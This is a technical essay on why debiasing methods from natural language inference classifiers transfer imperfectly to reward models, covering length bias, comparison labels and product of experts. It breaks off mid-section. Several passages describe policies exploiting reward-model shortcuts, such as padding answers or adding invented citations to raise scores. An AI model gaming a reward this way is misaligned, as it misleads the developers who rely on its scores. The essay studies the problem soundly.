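# Why debiasing a reward model differs from debiasing a classifier

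## The two settings: a debiased classifier and a reward model in training

Debiasing is any change to a model's data, loss or architecture meant to make the model rely less on a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is meant to measure. Researchers developed most text debiasing methods on classifiers, which sort a text into one of a few categories. A reward model instead gives a single score to a prompt and answer together, and developers use the scores to train a language model to write better answers. Reward models also learn shortcuts, of which answer length is the best known, and researchers have since tried several of the classifier methods on them.

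Three differences between the two settings might keep those methods from carrying over well to reward models. First, a reward model's training labels compare two answers. Second, the features it relies on, such as length, vary by degree and are sometimes real signs of quality. Third, training a language model against the reward model acts as a search for any shortcut that debiasing has left behind. This section describes both pipelines, starting with the older one.

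### Natural language inference and its shortcuts

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts, or leaves open a second sentence (the hypothesis). For example, the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock" and contradicts the hypothesis that she is not taking money for her sticks. The hypothesis that she sells them to provide for her family is labeled "neutral" because the premise leaves it open.

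*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) takes this example from SNLI, a Stanford dataset of about 550,000 labelled pairs, and the example shows the problem the paper studies. Crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and they fell into habits that gave away the label. They dropped numbers and genders for entailment, added a purpose for neutral, and put in a "not" for contradiction. Length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words or punctuation marks are neutral.

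The hypothesis-only baseline measures how much such habits reveal about the label. It is a classifier that never sees a premise, in training or testing, so it gets its correct answers without doing inference. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained one on each of ten datasets. On SNLI it reached 69.0%, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a successor with more genres, it reached 55.5% against 35.5%. It beat this kind of guessing on six of the ten datasets but not on the other four, which suggests that the clues come from how people build a dataset rather than from the task itself.

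Shortcuts can also depend on the relation between the two sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked at MNLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and does not in 261. A model can therefore do well on such pairs in training by answering "entailment" whenever the words overlap, even though overlap does not guarantee entailment. To detect models that use this shortcut, McCoy et al. built HANS, a challenge set, meaning a fixed test set on which a known shortcut gives wrong answers. In a typical item, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it.

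HANS has 30,000 items generated from templates. The overlap rule gives the right answer on half of them and the wrong one on the other half, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. The four models that McCoy and his co-authors tested came close to doing this, scoring nearly perfectly on the first half and, in most cases, below 10% on the second. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right and linguists 97%. The crowd workers' errors fell about equally on both halves, so word overlap doesn't explain them.

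Papers in this literature usually tested BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, trained it on MNLI six times and got an average of 84.7% on ordinary MNLI items and 62.9% on HANS. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, got similar scores of 84.3% and 61.1%. These scores are historical and don't describe current models. If BERT gets nearly all of the entailed items in HANS right, an average of 62.9% means it gets only about a quarter of the misleading ones right.

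### How researchers debias and test a classifier

In the protocol that developed around HANS, researchers train a model on the biased data with some correction for the bias, score the finished model on a challenge set, and then use it.

One example is confidence regularization, Utama and his co-authors' own method. They first train a weak model only on overlap features, such as the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. If the weak model gives the right label a high probability, the shortcut can solve that example. They then train a teacher, an ordinary BERT classifier, and flatten its predicted probabilities towards uniform on those examples only. Finally, they train a new BERT to match the teacher's probabilities, including the flattened ones, so that it learns from every example but is trained to be less confident where overlap alone gives the answer. They discard the weak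 model. The score on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, and accuracy on ordinary MNLI items stayed at 84.3%. Product of experts, which multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of a shortcut-only model during training, did about as well on HANS but lost some accuracy on MNLI.

Other groups change the training data rather than the training method. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) had a language model write new NLI pairs, dropped those that strengthened the link between a label and features such as overlap or hypothesis length, and trained an ordinary BERT on the rest. They too evaluated the model on fixed test sets, HANS and the "hard" subsets of SNLI and MNLI, which contain the items that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

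As Utama's paper points out, most of these sets come without a development set, a separate portion for tuning a method, so a careful researcher scores only once, at the end. After that, the classifier labels new pairs of sentences, which don't depend on the model and would be the same if it were retrained with different weights. This is so obvious for NLI that papers rarely mention it, but the whole protocol depends on it, because it makes a score on a fixed set informative about later use.

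### From preference pairs to a trained policy

A reward model starts out from preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt $x$ and two answers, with a label from a person (or from another model) for which answer is better. Write $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser. The reward model itself is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. To train it, developers need a way to get from two scores to the probability of a label, and the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

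$$\Pr(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, and the second equality comes from dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(x,y_w)}$. Training minimizes the negative log of this probability, averaged over pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer is ahead by 2, and 2.13 when it is behind by 2. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) puts it, comparisons identify the true reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt.

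The trained reward model then supplies the target for a second round of training. The language model in this round is called the policy, written $\pi$, and it starts as a copy of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a model that developers have already trained to follow instructions. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[\, r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

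The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for straying from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets its strength. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

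The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For example, if there are only two possible answers, and the reference policy gives each of them half the time while the trained policy gives the first one 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37.

The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form, which appears in Lamparth's paper and in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025):

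$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. For a single prompt the objective turns into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

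Errors in the reward affect the optimal policy exponentially. Suppose a reward model overrates a padded answer by 0.2 relative to a concise one. The error multiplies the odds of the padded answer by 1.2 at $\beta = 1$, by 7.4 at $\beta = 0.1$, and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.02$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore means stronger optimization of the whole reward, including its errors. The scale of the scores matters just as much, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. These figures describe the optimum, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

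Best-of-$n$ optimizes against a reward model with less compute and no further training. It draws $n$ answers from the reference policy, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives its KL divergence from the reference policy as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is 0.64 for $n = 4$ and 3.17 for $n = 64$, so the divergence grows slowly with $n$.

### Length bias and the argument for transfer

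In this pipeline, most of the increase in reward can come from a shortcut such as answer length, as an early study found. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter policies on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, which holds human comparisons of long answers to questions, training raised the average length of an answer from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. They grouped the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. These increases made up only 2% of the total gain, and the other 98% came from the shift to longer answers.

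Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scores answers only by length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. They acknowledge that the judges were language models and may favor long answers, so these win rates call for some caution. The effect of length was also uneven. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, about half of the gain in reward was unrelated to length, though the answers there started near the length limit and had little room to grow.

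Length in a reward model looks a lot like word overlap in an NLI model. The feature is easy to detect, it goes with the preferred label in the training data, and the model leans on it too hard. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, drew the natural conclusion. They cited the NLI debiasing papers, described length as a shortcut, and applied product of experts to a reward model. The reasoning behind a transfer of this kind goes roughly as follows:

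1. Classifiers and reward models both learn shortcuts from their training data.
2. Debiasing lowers a model's measured reliance on a shortcut.
3. Lower reliance on a fixed test means that the model is safer to use.
4. So the methods and tests from NLI should serve reward models as well.

Shen and colleagues also trained policies with the debiased reward model and examined the results, so they did not rely on the whole argument. But anyone who debiases a reward model and reports only a better benchmark score relies on all three premises.

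Both models learn shortcuts, but of different kinds. In NLI, a shortcut is a property of one input, such as a "not" in the hypothesis. With comparison labels, a shortcut has to be a difference between the two answers, because anything they share cancels in the loss. A method that checks whether an example contains the biasing feature therefore has to be reformulated for pairs before it applies to a reward model.

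Word overlap should not make a model answer "entailment" on a HANS item, so the right amount of reliance on it is zero and any reduction is progress. But a longer answer is sometimes better because it says more, so a reward model may be right to rely on length somewhat. Debiasing may well lower the measured reliance on length, in line with the premise, but it may also remove some real information about quality.

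Optimizing a policy against a reward model weakens the inference from a good result on a fixed test to safer use. Debiasing an NLI model doesn't change the sentences it is given, but debiasing a reward model changes the answers it has to score, because $r$ appears in the formula for $\pi^*$ and so affects what the policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues call the fixed collection of prompts and answers used for testing the audit distribution, and the answers that the optimized policy produces the policy-induced distribution. If a developer estimates the contribution of length on the audit distribution and subtracts it, the reliance on length measured there is zero by construction, regardless of what the policy later finds. This matters less when $\beta$ is large, because the policy then stays close to the reference policy, and a test built from the reference policy's answers still covers most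 of what the reward model will have to score.

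## Labels that compare two answers

To see which shortcuts a reward model can pick up from comparison labels, it helps to split its score into three parts:

$$r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)$$

Here $a$ depends only on the prompt, $b$ only on the answer, and $c$ on how the two go together. (The split isn't unique, but nothing below depends on that.) The prompt part drops out of the difference between two scores, which is all that the Bradley–Terry loss uses:

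$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = b(y_w) - b(y_l) + c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives this as a proposition, so no property of the prompt alone can serve as a shortcut. The gradient of the loss with respect to $a(x)$ is zero, so a reward model's final $a(x)$ comes from its initialization or from side effects of fitting the other two parts.

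The usual test can't detect $a(x)$ either. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, counting ties as half. A model that reads only the prompt gives both answers the same score, so its accuracy is exactly 50% on any dataset. This follows from the loss for preference pairs, whereas in NLI the accuracy of a premise-only model depends on how the dataset was built. In SNLI, the premise alone predicts very little about the label because workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise.

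The prompt can still affect the score through $c$. For example, a reward model can learn to score long answers higher on essay questions and short answers higher on arithmetic. So although the prompt can't itself be a shortcut, it can determine whether the model uses one.

### Shortcuts in the answer alone

The answer part $b(y)$ survives the subtraction, so a reward model can learn to prefer certain answers whatever the question was. The counterpart of the hypothesis-only baseline is a reward model trained without the prompt. Accuracy above 50% would mean that some of the labels can be predicted from the answers alone. In NLI, a hypothesis-only classifier that beats guessing has found an artifact, because entailment depends on the premise. But a reward model can beat guessing without the prompt by learning something real, such as that an answer full of garbled sentences is worse than a clear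 one under almost any prompt.

A cleaner approach is to keep the answers and change the prompt. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, takes several answers in different styles and writes a prompt to suit each one. One item, on the definition of "armed robbery", pairs a terse, formal answer with a prompt that asks for a precise legal definition, and a chatty answer with a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. A score based only on the answer ranks these two answers the same way under both prompts, so it gets one comparison right and the other wrong, which gives it 50% accuracy over a set of such swaps.

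Two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series reached 70.0% and 68.0% on RMGAP, and an older Skywork model reached 64.7%. These models do take the prompt into account, but far from reliably. The shortfall from 100% does not necessarily come entirely from ignoring the prompt, since a model may use the prompt and still misjudge which style suits it.

Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. *Omni-Reward* (2025) first recorded which answers such judges preferred without instructions, then gave them explicit criteria. Where the criteria conflicted with a judge's original preference, accuracy was 26.3% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and neither is a reward model trained on comparisons, so this is only supporting evidence.

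An experiment by Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, suggests one reason a reward model might neglect the prompt even though it could learn $c(x,y)$. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the answer, and used the reconstruction error to measure how far an answer strays from the prompt. On 300 test pairs covering helpfulness, math and safety, the decoder distinguished preferred answers from stylistic rewrites of them 87.7% of the time, but distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones only near 50% of the time.

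Plausibly, both answers in a typical pair address the prompt about equally well. Relevance then nearly cancels, as $a(x)$ does exactly, so training on the labels does little to make a reward model sensitive to relevance. Lu and colleagues added the reconstruction error to the training loss so that the learned reward falls as the error rises. A 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. They had to switch the term off for some safety examples, because a good refusal gets a high reconstruction error, as an off-topic answer would.

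The labels also don't show which part of an answer decided the comparison. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained reward models on answers cut to 50% or 40% of their tokens and found almost no loss of accuracy on RewardBench. Even with 25% of the tokens, the drop was small. A reward model can therefore get a respectable benchmark score without learning to check the second half of an answer. This doesn't prove that the models use shortcuts, because a good opening may well predict a good answer.

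A formatting bug in the released code of LoRe, a method for fitting reward models to individual users, may have produced the most extreme answer-only shortcut on record. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) describe the bug in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, where they used LoRe as a baseline. The code stored each chosen answer as a string and each rejected answer as a list, so only the rejected answers reached the model with brackets, quotes and commas around them. With this formatting, accuracy on held-out pairs was about 0.98. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both sides the same way, accuracy fell to about 0.59, no better than the pretrained reward model that LoRe starts from.

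The held-out pairs had the same brackets as the training pairs, so testing on them made the bug look like a success. If the code had put brackets around both answers, the brackets would have cancelled in the loss and not done this damage. Processing both answers in exactly the same way is therefore a practical safeguard.

### Learned from differences, used one at a time

When developers train a policy with the standard objective, which *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) sets out, the reward model scores each generated answer by itself instead of comparing two. The score therefore includes the arbitrary part $a(x)$ again.

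Adding $a(x)$ to the reward shifts the average score of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. (In the formula for $\pi^*$, the constant $Z(x)$ absorbs it.) The shift has no effect on best-of-$n$ either, because best-of-$n$ only compares answers to one prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, explicitly uses differences, measuring each answer's score against those of other answers to the same prompt. The shift matters if someone compares scores across prompts. A developer who keeps every answer with a score above 5 will keep bad answers to prompts with a high $a(x)$ and throw out good answers to prompts with a low $a(x)$.

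Comparison labels also leave out how much better one answer is, since a narrow win and a clear one produce the same label. The Bradley–Terry model recovers some of this from many pairs together, because mixed labels on similar pairs pull the predicted difference towards zero. Explicit information about strength still helps. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement between annotators as a sign of strength on the MultiPref dataset and gained 3.0 points on RewardBench over plain Bradley–Terry training. Much of the gain came from the part of the benchmark that tests whether an answer sticks to the prompt, which is where answer-only shortcuts would hurt most. The method also matched the plain model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Annotators' response times did poorly as a sign of strength.

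*Omni-Reward* found that language models judged answers significantly more accurately side by side than one by one. The usual kind of reward model can't make side-by-side judgments, even in training, because it scores each answer without access to the other.

### How much weight length gets

Length is a feature of the answer, so it remains after the subtraction. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) work out how much weight it receives, under simplifying assumptions, in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They mainly analyze Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. But their loss becomes the ordinary reward-model loss when $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy is dropped, and the derivation below uses this simpler case.

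Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$. Some features are causal, meaning that they determine how good the answer is, and others are spurious, meaning that they don't. Write $d = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$ for the feature difference between winner and loser. With unlimited data, training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\theta^\top d)\big], \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[(1 - \sigma(\theta^\top d))\, d\,\big]$$

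When the margins $\theta^\top d$ are small, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$. (Moya and colleagues put the error of this approximation below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2.) Substituting it gives

$$\nabla L(\theta) \approx -\tfrac12 \mu + \tfrac14 \Sigma\theta, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[d], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[d\,d^\top]$$

and setting the gradient to zero gives

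$$\theta = 2\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

Each entry of $\mu$ is the average amount by which winners exceed losers on one feature, and $\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix of these differences, which measures how large they are and how they vary together. In DPO the factor is $2/\beta$, and $\theta$ is the change from the reference policy's weights.

Moya and colleagues use this solution to derive their main theorem, which is that spurious features "generically" get a nonzero weight if either of two conditions holds. The first is mean bias, where winners and losers differ on average in the spurious feature ($\mu_s \neq 0$). The second is correlation between spurious and causal differences ($\Sigma_{sc} \neq 0$), which they call correlation leakage because it makes weight leak from one to the other. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the result already assumes an unlimited amount.

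An example with two features, quality and length, shows how the two effects interact. Let

$$\Sigma = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \mu_{\text{quality}} = 0.5$$

so that better answers tend to be longer, and winners tend to be better. Now vary the average length difference between winners and losers. The weights below are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, without the common factor of 2.

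| Average length difference | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 |

In the last row, a developer notices that winners are longer on average, and drops or reweights pairs until the average difference is zero, while the correlation between quality and length stays at 0.5. Surprisingly, the reward model then learns to prefer short answers. Winners in this dataset are better than losers, and better answers are usually longer, so winners should be longer on average too. If they aren't, then the shorter of two equally good answers must win more often, and the model learns this pattern.

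For a single spurious feature the solution can be rearranged to make this visible:

$$\theta_s = 2\,\frac{\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\mu_c}{\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\Sigma_{cs}}$$

The term $\Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\mu_c$, which is 0.25 in the example, is the length difference predicted from the winners' higher quality. The numerator is the remaining length difference. In Moya and colleagues' version of the formula, the first row of the table has a mean-bias term of 0.53 and a leakage term of −0.33. The name "leakage" is slightly misleading here because this term pushes the model away from length, and if a developer removes only the mean bias, nothing offsets it.

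The typical margin in this example is around 1, which is near the limit of where the approximation is accurate. But if the differences follow a joint normal distribution, the exact solution is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ for margins of any size, so the signs in the table are still correct.

Balancing can work if a developer removes the correlation between length and quality as well as the average difference, because the length weight is then zero. Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in length and labels them at random. But if the developer matches the two lengths within every pair, the labels contain no information about length.

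The same arithmetic applies to a common diagnostic, which tests whether length alone predicts preference. Eldagla and colleagues report that choosing the answer with more words predicted the preference in only 50.8% of 66,540 held-out pairs. They conclude that length does not predict preference, which is right for length by itself. But a reward model trained on such data may still have a length weight well away from zero if length and quality are correlated in it, as in the last row of the table.

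### The exception behind "generically"

In the middle row of the table, winners are longer on average, length correlates with quality, and length still gets no weight. Both of the theorem's conditions hold and its conclusion fails. The word "generically" covers this. Moya and colleagues define it as "outside a set of measure zero", which means that if someone picked $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ at random, the two effects would almost never cancel exactly. The condition for them to cancel is

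$$\mu_s = \Sigma_{sc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,\mu_c$$

However, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ don't come from a random draw. The annotator's choices connect them. Take two answers with feature difference $\Delta$, and an annotator who judges by quality alone and prefers the first with probability $\sigma(w^\top \Delta_c)$. If the first answer wins, $d = \Delta$, and otherwise $d = -\Delta$. Averaging over both outcomes gives

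$$\mu = \mathbb{E}\big[(2\sigma(w^\top\Delta_c) - 1)\,\Delta\big] \approx \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\,\Delta_c^\top\big]\, w$$

The causal part of this is $\mu_c \approx \tfrac12\Sigma_{cc}w$ and the spurious part is $\mu_s \approx \tfrac12\Sigma_{sc}w$. Eliminating $w$ gives the cancellation condition. So when an annotator ignores length, the labels fall, to first order, into the special case that the theorem excludes, and the reward model learns the weights $w$ on quality and zero on length.

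For a Bradley–Terry annotator, the length weight is zero even without the approximation. With weights $(w, 0)$, the reward model reproduces the annotator's probabilities exactly, so no other weights can achieve a lower loss. If the average length difference is proportional to the quality difference, the length weight is also zero for any other annotator who judges only by quality.

This is in tension with how Moya and colleagues present their result. They assume that changing a spurious feature while holding the causal ones fixed leaves human preferences unchanged, and they say that spurious learning arises from the structure of the data even when the objective is correctly specified. Their theorem is correct as stated, and it needs only the statistics of $d$, not a particular model of the annotator. But the annotator determines which statistics occur. Correct preference data does not produce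 a length bias unless something else goes wrong, at least for a reward model that can detect quality and is trained to the optimum.

An annotator who likes length for its own sake is the obvious candidate for the source of a length bias. One of the paper's simulations works this way, with independent features and a simulated annotator who gives weight to the spurious ones. The trained model learns those weights, which is correct given its labels. Another simulation has no annotator and draws the feature differences directly from a normal distribution with an arbitrary mean. The theory fits this simulation well, but the simulation can't show what effect correct labels would have.

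A less obvious candidate is a reward model with an imperfect measure of quality. In the middle row, the annotator judges by quality alone. If the model's input is instead quality plus independent noise of equal variance, the second moment of observed quality doubles to 2 and everything else stays the same. The weights change from 0.5 on quality and 0 on length to 0.21 and 0.14. A correctly trained model now uses length because it helps predict the part of quality that the noise obscures.

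Two more of Moya and colleagues' experiments are roughly of this kind. In one, a small neural network learned from labels that depended on a hidden quality variable. The causal inputs were noisy readings of that variable (noise scale 1.0), and one of the spurious inputs was a much cleaner reading (0.15). When the researchers reversed the spurious correlation, the network got only about 25% of pairs right, and increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs didn't improve its accuracy. In the other experiment, a language model learned to choose between hotels from labels that depended only on true utility. Attributes such as lobby size tracked utility closely in training. Accuracy was 92% with the correlation intact, 74% without it, and 64% with it reversed.

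Stopping training early or limiting the size of the weights can also leave a bias. The first gradient step moves $\theta$ in the direction of $\mu$, which includes length whenever better answers are longer. In a simulation with a quality-only annotator, the weight on spurious features rose past its predicted value, then fell, but was still too high after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this to margins too large for their approximation. It also looks like a weight that rises early in training and falls slowly. The bias can become permanent if a limit keeps the model's weight on quality below the annotator's, because some weight on length then makes up for part of the shortfall. Under a very tight limit, the best weights are proportional to $\mu$, so in the example length would get half as much weight as quality. The paper's experiments on deployment error combine quality-only labels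 with a limit of this type.

Of these departures, the reward model's imperfect information about quality is probably the hardest to avoid. No real reward model has a clean "quality" input, and it is much easier to count words than to check whether a proof is right. So Moya and colleagues' practical warning seems sound, although it rests on what the model can observe rather than on the theorem alone. The right fix also depends on why the model favors length. Better annotators would fix labels that reward length, but they wouldn't help a model that uses length because it can't evaluate the proof.

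### Is this still a classifier?

A skeptic could say that none of this is specific to preferences. Logistic regression is a classifier, and Moya and colleagues describe the problem as logistic regression on feature differences. Eldagla and colleagues fit their reward directions the same way, to differences between embeddings. The sign reversal from balancing one feature while ignoring a correlated one can happen in any regression, and so can the bias from noisy inputs. An NLI dataset balanced for hypothesis length but not for other features could go wrong in the same way.

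Training a reward model on pairs of answers is mostly like training a classifier, which makes it easier to transfer debiasing methods that act on a classifier's loss. But each input is a pair of answers rather than a single one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes the reward model's score as a prediction of the probability that an answer falls in the "chosen" category. This is convenient shorthand, but an answer is only chosen relative to another answer. Length is also relative in this setting, since a 200-word answer is the longer one in a pair with a 100-word answer but the shorter one in a pair with a 400-word answer. A flag for length therefore has to describe the pair, and its sign changes if the two answers swap places.

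The larger difference is that developers deploy an NLI classifier as trained, but with a reward model they take out the classifier's scoring function and apply it to single answers that the policy is free to change. This matters most for features that never differed within a training pair. The labels don't determine the weight on such a feature, and $\Sigma$ is not invertible, as the derivation above requires it to be. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a reward model's scores away from the labeled data are learned rather than observed.

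Suppose no answer in the training pairs contains an invented citation. The reward model may still give such citations a positive weight left over from pretraining, and no comparison in the data could have corrected it. The weight makes no difference on held-out pairs from the same source, because neither answer contains an invented citation. But when a policy adds one to an answer, that answer gets a higher score.

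## Product of experts: one method in both settings

Product of experts needed fewer changes than most debiasing methods to go from NLI to reward models, so it is a good test of what carries over between the two settings. In both, researchers train the main model together with a bias expert, a model that receives only (or mostly) the shortcut as input. The expert accounts for whatever the shortcut can explain, and the researchers discard it after training.

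### The recipe for NLI

The version by Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, has four steps:

1. Train the bias expert on the ordinary labels and freeze it. For each example it gives a probability $b$ to every label.
2. Combine its probabilities with the main model's probabilities $p$ by multiplying and renormalizing, which is the same as computing $\text{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$.
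3. Compute the usual loss on the combined prediction, but update only the main model.
4. After training, delete the expert and predict with $p$ alone.

With two labels, let $m$ and $w$ be the log odds that the main model and the expert give to the correct label. The combined log odds are $m + w$, and the gradient on $m$ has size $1 - \sigma(m + w)$. If the main model gives both labels equal probability ($m = 0$), this size is 0.5 when the expert does too, 0.05 when the expert favors the correct label with $w = 3$, and 0.95 when it favors the wrong one with $w = -3$. So the main model learns little from examples the shortcut already solves and a lot from examples the expert gets confidently wrong.

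Sanh and colleagues used a 4-million-parameter language model as the expert. They did not specify the shortcuts, but the model learned them anyway. Of the 1,000 training examples that it got most confidently wrong, 43% had a negation in the hypothesis and the model predicted contradiction. In another 43%, the premise and hypothesis had high word overlap and the model predicted entailment.

The name "product of experts" is sometimes used more loosely. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) gives less weight to any example on which a hypothesis-only model is confident. This isn't equivalent to the original method, because it also gives less weight to examples the hypothesis-only model gets confidently wrong, and the main model learns the most from those in the original method.

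In Sanh and colleagues' experiments, the method raised BERT-base's accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on the half of HANS where word overlap misleads. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the other half, and from 84.5% to 81.4% on ordinary MNLI items. The model had partly learned to treat word overlap as evidence against entailment. They also list two earlier product-of-experts results. The first is 71.2% on the misleading half and 64.7% on the other half, while the second is 33.3% and 96.0%. The wide gap between them shows that the choice of expert and the way it is trained matter a great deal.

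These results are dated, and even the recent NLI work uses old models. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose shortcuts as small programs, checked which ones a classifier relied on, and built a shallow bias expert from them. Product of experts then raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points over three runs, and lowered MNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa, a stronger model from 2019, improved from 74.5% to 78.0% on HANS.

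They also tried the method on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic comments where the shortcut is the mention of a group such as a religion. It did worse there than retraining the classifier's last layer on balanced data. When they replaced an expert based on single-word statistics with one based on their own features, the main model became more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic ones for all eight groups. They interpret this as heavier suppression of the link between identity and toxicity, so debiasing can overshoot in a classifier too.

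### The same sum for preference pairs

For a preference pair, the two possible labels are "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better". Write $\Delta r$ for the difference between the two answers' scores under the main model and $\Delta b$ for the difference under the expert. Multiplying their probabilities and renormalizing gives

$$\frac{\sigma(\Delta r)\,\sigma(\Delta b)}{\sigma(\Delta r)\,\sigma(\Delta b) + \sigma(-\Delta r)\,\sigma(-\Delta b)} = \sigma(\Delta r + \Delta b)$$

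because the odds are $e^{\Delta r}$ and $e^{\Delta b}$, and multiplying them adds the exponents. Product of experts on pairs is therefore an ordinary Bradley–Terry model whose score is $r + b$. The labels train the sum, and the developer keeps $r$ and discards $b$. The gradient argument from NLI carries over without any change.

But the labels don't determine how to split the sum. Take any function $h$ of an answer's length, add it to $r$, and subtract it from $b$:

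$$(r + h) + (b - h) = r + b$$

Every predicted probability stays the same, and so does the loss, regardless of the amount of data. But the reward that the policy receives changes by $h$, so it could now strongly favor or penalize long answers. If the expert reads the whole answer rather than only its length, $h$ can be any function of the answer that both models can represent.

The same ambiguity exists in NLI, where $h$ would be a function of word overlap added to one model's logits and subtracted from the other's. The likelihood can't determine the split between the two models, so something else has to, such as the order of training, the capacity of the expert, or an extra term in the loss.

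### What a frozen length expert leaves behind

Training the expert first and freezing it fixes the split, which we can calculate with the linear approximation from the previous section. As before, let the differences in quality and length have unit variance and a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the annotator judges by quality alone, with a weight of 1. Winners then exceed losers by about 0.5 in quality and 0.25 in length.

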